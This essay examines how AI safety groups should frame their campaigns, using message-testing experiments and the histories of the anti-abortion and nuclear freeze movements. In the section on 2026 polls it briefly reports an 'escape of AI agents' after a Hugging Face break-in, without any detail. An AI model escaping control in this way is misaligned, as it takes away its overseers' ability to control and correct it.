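Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

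One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

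The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some results are likely to look significant by chance. The adjusted *p*-value allows for this, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
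| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

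The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they mostly left concern about immediate harms unchanged or raised it slightly. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though their article's title makes a stronger claim. In June, participants overall also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

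The result fits the argument of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that cites it. But the result is about how individual readers think, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with limited time has to choose between subjects even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

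*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers politics as well as individuals. It finds little support for the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown. This is only partly reassuring, since growing interest in AI can raise attention to both kinds of risk even while work on one takes money and staff from work on the other.

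AI safety groups that recruit through milder concerns have the opposite worry, that a parent who hears only about chatbots and children might become less concerned about losing control of AI. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only about immediate harms, but their article gives effect sizes only for the catastrophic headlines. Their data are public, so someone else could estimate the effect of reading only about immediate harms, at least on opinions measured in the same survey.

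### What to say first

The technology founder who wrote the forum essay, a newcomer to AI safety, argues that money buys lobbyists and access, which matter most while an issue is technical and few voters are paying attention. Once the issue can decide elections, politicians have to weigh the money against the votes. The founder wants the public to make AI such an issue, starting with harms that are specific, local and immediate, and wants experts to write the rules.

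The founder takes Britain's Online Safety Act as a model. The act followed the death of Molly Russell, whose father campaigned about the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. Although one kind of harm prompted the act, the government has since added new offences and extended it to AI chatbots. Public support for child safety protected it from repeal.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from a trial by Social Change Lab. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. According to the founder, 3,467 British adults read about various harms, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

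The founder does not report how many people signed after reading about each harm, so 14 against 100 does not necessarily mean a sevenfold difference in signatures. Accounts of the lab's research also differ on which concern ranked highest. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) lists AI-enabled warfare as the greatest concern and the most likely to prompt protest. Perhaps warfare worried people most, but environmental harms made them most ready to act.

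Extinction came last in both the American and the British test, even though they used different methods. That is reasonably strong evidence against opening a mass campaign with it. The results are much less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs came first in the United States but well behind environmental harms in Britain, and Seismic did not test environmental harms.

One reader supported the essay's argument from their own experience, saying they consider extinction risk massively overblown and would not join a movement devoted solely to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. Another reader asked which harms, and what measures against them. That is a good question to ask any recruit of this kind, because the answer might be rules on chatbots that leave companies free to build whatever they like.

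The founder claims that narrow laws can grow into broad ones, but concedes that this is unproven and calls it the claim most worth testing. The extensions of the Online Safety Act that the founder describes concern what people see and do on online services, and none of them governs how a company trains a powerful model. California passed a law on companion chatbots and a law on catastrophic risks from frontier developers in the same 2025 session, but as separate bills, so the narrow law did not grow into the broad one.

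Trippenbach and colleagues recommend the same order, provided that campaigners deliberately connect each everyday harm to general measures such as testing before release, independent audits and liability. Otherwise the pressure may produce only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. They cite Leicht to argue against building a movement narrowly about AI safety, but he also opposes the broader movement they want.

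A critic could also reply that the audience matters more than the message, as ControlAI's results with British parliamentarians suggest. A parliamentarian who meets an adviser for half an hour can ask questions, while Seismic's respondents only compared short messages. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that brief explainers raised concern about AI risk among 100 participants in a pilot study, but that sample is too small to prove much. Social Change Lab's participants also spent time reading about each harm and still ranked extinction last.

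The founder's comparison of real campaigns is less convincing than the trial. It contrasts PauseAI's London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the difference in participation may not show which concern moves people more.

### How much one conversation changes

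Even a well-chosen message usually changes people's opinions only a little. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman sent canvassers to talk to voters on their doorsteps about immigration. When canvasser and voter exchanged personal stories without judging each other, voters' attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations, which matches Segerie's figure for such conversations. The shift lasted at least four months. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect.

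A shift of 0.08 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of voters supported a policy beforehand, it would raise support to about 53%.

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines seem to have had a larger effect. If the standard deviation of answers on their five-point scale was about one point, the 0.25-point rise is a quarter of a standard deviation, or three times the doorstep effect. However, they measured it in the same survey that showed people the headlines, so it could have faded within days. Most people also have firmer views on immigration than on an AI takeover, so opinions about AI may change more easily but also revert more easily.

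The importance of stories gives some support to John Sherman's belief that neighbours persuade people better than experts do. It also suggests that warnings about extinction have a further disadvantage, because people who fear it have usually had only an argument to offer, while a mother whose son became attached to a chatbot can tell that story on a doorstep.

### Polls around the summer of 2026

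The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 may have changed that. All the message tests described here and the year's main British polls came before it.

In May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten Britons worried about AI's economic effects. Six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reported that 52% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June saw more risks than benefits in AI. This was up from 48% in October 2023, a small rise given how much the technology had changed.

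Politicians may pay more attention to which voters are worried. According to *UK Compass*, voters who have left Labour since the 2024 general election are markedly more concerned about AI than those who stayed. This doesn't show that AI made them leave, but it gives Labour MPs a reason to ask whether it did.

None of these surveys can show whether the summer's incidents changed the ranking of concerns. They may have, because public interest in AI follows vivid events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of particular deaths in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. The founder adds that child safety came up much more often in the open answers to Social Change Lab's trial in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked.

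The escape of AI agents gives campaigners a comparable event for loss of control, and PauseAI's sign-ups surged after the escape. But PauseAI's volunteers are among the most alarmed people in the country, so their number shows little about how everyone else ranks the risks. Repeating Seismic's test with the same 18 messages would test this more directly. It need not be expensive, since Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for experiments in two countries.

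### What happens to recruits after they join

Repeating the test would still measure only what people prefer at the time. Seismic recorded choices between messages, Hoes and Gilardi recorded ratings, and Social Change Lab recorded at most a signature. A group deciding whether to recruit through milder concerns needs to know whether people drawn in by jobs or child safety later work on existential risk or come to believe in it, and none of these studies followed people to find out.

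Some activists in earlier movements acquired their beliefs only after they joined, so a mother who volunteers because she worries about chatbots might come to fear losing control of AI after a year among people who do. Or she might leave as soon as a child-safety law passes.

The more people the milder message attracts, the smaller the share who need to move on to existential risk. If child safety brings in three times as many volunteers as extinction does, a group gets as many long-term workers on existential risk even if each volunteer is only a third as likely to end up doing that work. If each is a tenth as likely, the group has mostly recruited child-safety campaigners, which may still be worth doing.

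A careful study would assign the messages at random and follow up with everyone who joined. Suppose that a year later, 30% of those recruited with a message about extinction and 20% of those recruited with one about child safety were working mainly on loss of control. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 recruits in each group. If one person in 50 joins after seeing a message, the researchers would have to show each message to about 14,500 people, or more if some recruits stopped responding.

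A campaign group such as PauseAI could get a rougher answer at almost no cost. It could ask the volunteers who signed up in September why they joined and how likely they think extinction is, then repeat the questions a year later. People who join because of extinction risk differ from the others at the start, so the comparison would not prove that the message caused any later difference. PauseAI would also have to track down volunteers who had left, since those who stay are the most likely to have come to share its view.

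## Two earlier movements: anti-abortion activists and the nuclear freeze

AI campaign groups do not seem to have tracked what their recruits come to believe, but the sociologist Ziad Munson has studied this in the American anti-abortion movement. In *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), he examined how activists got involved and when they formed their opinions. The 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons bears on whether a movement can grow very fast without losing control of its demand.

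### Joining first, believing later

Munson took the life histories of 82 activists in four parts of the country and compared them with people who had never become active. According to *The Accidental Activists*, Jon Shields's 2010 review of the book, only 13% of the activists, about 11 people, had gone looking for an organisation to join. About half had been ambivalent or had favoured abortion rights before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* reports that on the day of their first event, 23% favoured abortion rights and 20% were undecided, a total of 43%, or about 35 people.

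People usually became activists through the same sequence of events. First, a change in a person's life, such as a move or a new job, left her more open to new ideas. She then came into contact with an organisation, often through a friend or colleague, and took part in something, sometimes mainly to please that person. She formed a firm conviction only after that, and gradually. One woman first attended a legislative hearing on abortion because a doctor she trusted urged her to go. One activist in five also became religious during or after this process.

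Requiring belief at the first event would have turned away about two in five of these future activists. An organiser on another issue, quoted in Commons Library's *How do we build movements that welcome people*, thinks the best persuasion is "self-persuasion through the work", such as canvassing or phoning voters. The congressional aide might change her mind in the same way after a year of explaining loss of control to senators' offices.

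### The people who never came back

These percentages describe people who ended up as activists. A group deciding whom to recruit needs to know how many unconvinced newcomers ever get that far. In a group of 100 activists, 43 would have been unconvinced at their first event. If those 43 came from 60 unconvinced attendees, 72% stayed and changed their minds. If they came from 1,000, about 4% did. Munson's figures are consistent with either case, and finding out which is closer to the truth would require a list of everyone who attended even one event, including those who never came back.

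The activists were also recalling past opinions, sometimes from many years earlier. Some may have exaggerated their old doubts because they were proud of changing their minds, while others may have played them down out of embarrassment. It is hard to say which error is more common.

The organisations matter as much as the newcomers. A newcomer to an anti-abortion meeting found leaders who had already settled their position on abortion and would not reopen the question for her. Members' reasons varied much more. Shields reports Munson's estimate that nearly a quarter of the sample wanted to defend the traditional family or control sexuality, while others talked about civil rights, protecting the weak or the will of God. Munson thought this made the movement ideologically incoherent. Shields replied that a person can hold all of these concerns without contradiction. Either way, the movement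 tolerated many reasons for one position, much as PauseAI's American branch does. Humans First had no such settled position when its new chair arrived, and its main campaign changed within months.

If people can adopt the beliefs of those around them, they can also lose beliefs they already hold. Bernard Nathanson helped to found NARAL, a leading abortion-rights organisation, and later became one of the best-known opponents of abortion. He would have met any belief requirement NARAL set at its founding. An AI safety group that hires someone who believes in existential risk, then sends her to work among sceptics for several years, has less assurance that she will keep that belief than its hiring process suggests.

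### A demand that fitted on a placard

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral". The organisers of the first local vote had called the proposal a moratorium, but one of them recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they switched to "freeze" because it was a better term.

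Forsberg and her allies had already dropped other demands. She had first wanted to combine the freeze with a ban on military intervention abroad, according to Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The organisation whose meeting she addressed in 1979 also wanted to halt nuclear power. In FoundSF's *Smile and say "Freeze"*, a radical activist complained that the campaign would not take a stand against nuclear power, after people like him had spent years trying to connect it with nuclear weapons. The founders therefore made the largest change to their demands before the campaign grew, and they made it to help the campaign grow.

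The freeze campaign did better than its organizers had planned. They meant to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the public, and to enter elections last. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored this plan and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. It won in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day, according to Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. On 12 June 1982, supporters filled Central Park in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, and a Macmillan history textbook puts it at about 750,000. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

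Fear of annihilation was the freeze campaign's main theme, which counts against concluding from recent message tests that a warning of mass death cannot build a mass movement. But people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and members of Reagan's administration were talking openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In a 1982 Newsweek poll that Maar cites, a third of respondents thought the administration's policies made such a war more likely. The campaign also made a request that voters could understand in one sentence.

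### What the House of Representatives voted for

Once the word "freeze" was popular, politicians with quite different aims started to use it. The Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded a "myriad" of freeze resolutions in Congress.

| Version | Date | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's *Call* | April 1980 | Both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new delivery systems |
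| Kennedy-Hatfield resolution | March 1982 | An immediate freeze on testing, production and deployment |
| Jackson-Warner resolution | March 1982 | A freeze at equal and sharply reduced levels |
| Resolution passed by the House | May 1983 | Negotiators should pursue an immediate freeze and decide "when and how" to achieve it; the freeze ends if reductions do not follow in time |

The Jackson-Warner version put the freeze after the reductions, so a senator could support both it and Reagan's new missiles. Reagan's staff saw a chance to draw in freeze supporters. Maar quotes a memo in which James Cicconi, an aide to the White House chief of staff, argued that the administration had to adopt the "freeze language" to co-opt much of the movement.

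In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder text that called for arms reductions (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). One member changing sides would have stopped it. The campaign tried again the next year and won by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, but by then the resolution was weak. It was non-binding, and its opponents had added a condition about reductions just before the final vote (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). In a statement the next day, Reagan called one amendment that stressed reductions "especially welcome" (Reagan Library, 1983). The local magazine Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the final text neither endorsed his policy nor totally repudiated it, although repudiating it had been the main purpose.

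Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads, by 239 to 186 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The freeze and the MX together received 517 votes in a chamber of 435 members, so at least 82 members, nearly three in ten of the freeze's supporters, must have voted for both. The MX survived again in July by only 220 to 207, and after two more votes it went into production, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984).

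Maar blames part of this on growth. The campaign gained a diverse base, moved from town meetings to Washington and tied itself to politicians who could praise the freeze one month and fund the MX missile the next, and in his words it "lost its message". That is true of the message Congress heard, but it doesn't support the fear that newcomers will take over an organisation from within, because the people who diluted the demand were House members who had never joined the campaign. The campaign's national coordinator, Randall Kehler, had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the authorities during the Vietnam War, but hiring more people that committed would not have changed the House's amendments.

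A clearer definition would not have been enough either. Forsberg had spent four pages explaining what she meant by a freeze, but the senators still used the word as they liked. Supporters of AI "red lines" are now asking for agreed definitions. These would give them something to hold governments to, but would not stop a government from announcing red lines of its own.

### How much the campaign achieved

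Wittner judges the campaign more generously. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, soon after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution appeared, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He then found a partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met leaders of the Western peace movement. Wittner writes that by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, and that the campaign had secured its objectives.

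The political scientist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World* (2024), also thinks the freeze had influence, but less. He counts Reagan's change of language as a small success that led to more substantial ones. He argues that such movements usually get much less than they ask for, and that they fade when a government appears to be handling the problem again. The administration returned to arms control, marching seemed less urgent, and the coalition broke up. Meanwhile, military spending rose and NATO placed new nuclear missiles in Europe.

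The evidence that the campaign had an early effect on Reagan's words is good, because the timing fits and internal memos show that the White House was watching the campaign closely. The claim about the 1990s is much weaker. Gorbachev had many reasons to end the arms race, and a halt that came a decade late, after the MX and the European missiles, was not the freeze that people in Vermont had voted for. Whether the campaign succeeded also depends on which goal it is judged by. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, Forsberg described the original purpose as building popular support for the people in Washington who wanted good arms control agreements. By that standard the campaign did well, though she may have remembered a more modest goal once the ambitious one was out of reach.

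A history published by Macmillan argues that the nuclear freeze campaign lacked a militant wing, which encouraged politicians to co-opt it and concede little of substance. Wittner's account gives that same moderation as a reason for the campaign's broad support. A more militant campaign might have won more from Congress, or it might have lost the support of the Vermont town meetings. We can't tell which, because there was only one campaign to observe.

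The organisation itself did take up many other issues, after it had shrunk and merged with an older peace group in 1987, when members and money were harder to find. AI safety groups tend to worry about how success will affect their message, but a group that is losing supporters also has reasons to broaden its message.

### Widening the frame

Sociologists use the term "frame extension" for when a movement widens its stated concerns to include issues that are secondary to its main aim but matter to the people it hopes to attract, as AI safety groups do when they add jobs or child safety to their message. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork on religious, peace and neighbourhood movements, and describes frame extension as one of four ways to link a movement's outlook with that of possible recruits.

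The New York rally, for example, had the theme "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", and the second half offered something to people who cared more about poverty than about missiles. When Reagan spoke to Catholics in Connecticut that August, a protester interrupted him, shouting against nuclear weapons and for jobs for the poor.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of appeal works. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that protesters responded more to frames about their everyday lives than to abstract, technical or distant ones. They also responded more when the frame blamed a specific person or organisation. An AI company and its chief executive are convenient targets for such blame. But her subjects were already at protests, so the finding is weak evidence about people who stay at home.

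Robert Benford, who co-wrote the 1986 article, later found that extending the frame set off disputes within the American peace movement over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. An AI safety group that adds data centres to its message can expect a similar dispute over turf, in which new members ask why the researchers get to decide.

Opponents can also use a second concern to divide a movement's supporters. In 1982 the American Catholic bishops were preparing a letter against the arms race, and some of them were linking disarmament with abortion and poverty as parts of one defence of life. A conservative Catholic magazine objected to placing the freeze above abortion. Maar found an anonymous letter from that December, which had circulated in the Reagan administration and suggested, in capitals, using "THE ABORTION ISSUE" to divide the bishops' supporters. Reagan agreed with the bishops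 about abortion, so he could appeal to their followers without giving up any missiles. The 2025 moratorium compromise included a similar offer, an exemption for child-safety laws.

### What applies to AI policy groups

Munson's findings apply best to volunteers. Someone who comes to a PauseAI meeting with a friend, helps at a stall and slowly becomes alarmed follows much the same path as his activists. A paid recruit's salary gives her a reason to stay and perhaps to say the right things, so an employer learns less from her staying. But she spends every working day among people who fear extinction. A Horizon fellow works in a host office, and if she picks up anyone's views, they will probably be that office's. The study therefore supports hiring the aide more strongly than it supports placing her in the Senate and hoping she comes to fear extinction there.

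Committed members also need to outnumber recruits who have doubts. The anti-abortion groups could absorb doubters because their leaders were certain and newcomers joined a few at a time. A small AI safety group that doubled its staff in a year by hiring people with milder concerns would be in a much worse position to absorb them.

Another difference is that the anti-abortion movement had time to wait while recruits became convinced in stages. A group that expects dangerous AI systems within three years cannot plan around recruits who take two years to persuade. It can recruit for skill and welcome any later conversion without relying on it, or it can look for people who are already at a turning point in their lives, such as recent graduates and engineers leaving technology companies. Fellowships already attract many of these people.

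Copying the method is also uncomfortable because opposition to abortion rests largely on a moral judgement, whereas the belief that AI may kill everyone is partly a prediction. A group that converts its staff mainly through companionship should be careful about treating their agreement as evidence, since a prediction does not become more accurate when friends share it.

The freeze campaign's closest counterpart today is Stop the AI Race. Both campaigns asked rivals to stop together, which depends on verification. Meyer thinks citizen movements are badly suited to supervising how such agreements are negotiated and enforced. Verification is probably harder for AI, because training runs are harder to find than missile silos.

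Technology also undercut the freeze campaign. On 23 March 1983, with the House about to vote on the freeze, Reagan announced a plan to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Angela Santese notes in *The SDI* that the announcement surprised some of his own staff. Forsberg's demand still made sense afterwards because it covered nuclear weapons in general and, unlike the training limits that AI campaigners proposed in 2023, did not depend on a particular number or model. But Reagan could now claim to have a better way of ending the danger, and nobody could prove him wrong for years. An AI company facing a popular call for a pause could do the same by announcing a promising new safety technique.

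The votes of May 1983 are the most useful part of this history for groups that collect politicians' signatures. Members of Congress risked almost nothing by supporting a freeze resolution, and the MX vote showed which of them would give up a weapon for it. If ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were no firmer than the freeze's supporters in the House, at least 27 of them would back the government on the first vote that mattered. A campaign can test its supporters' commitment earlier by asking for a politically risky promise alongside the declaration, such as voting against a named project or defying the party whip on a particular clause, though it would collect fewer names.
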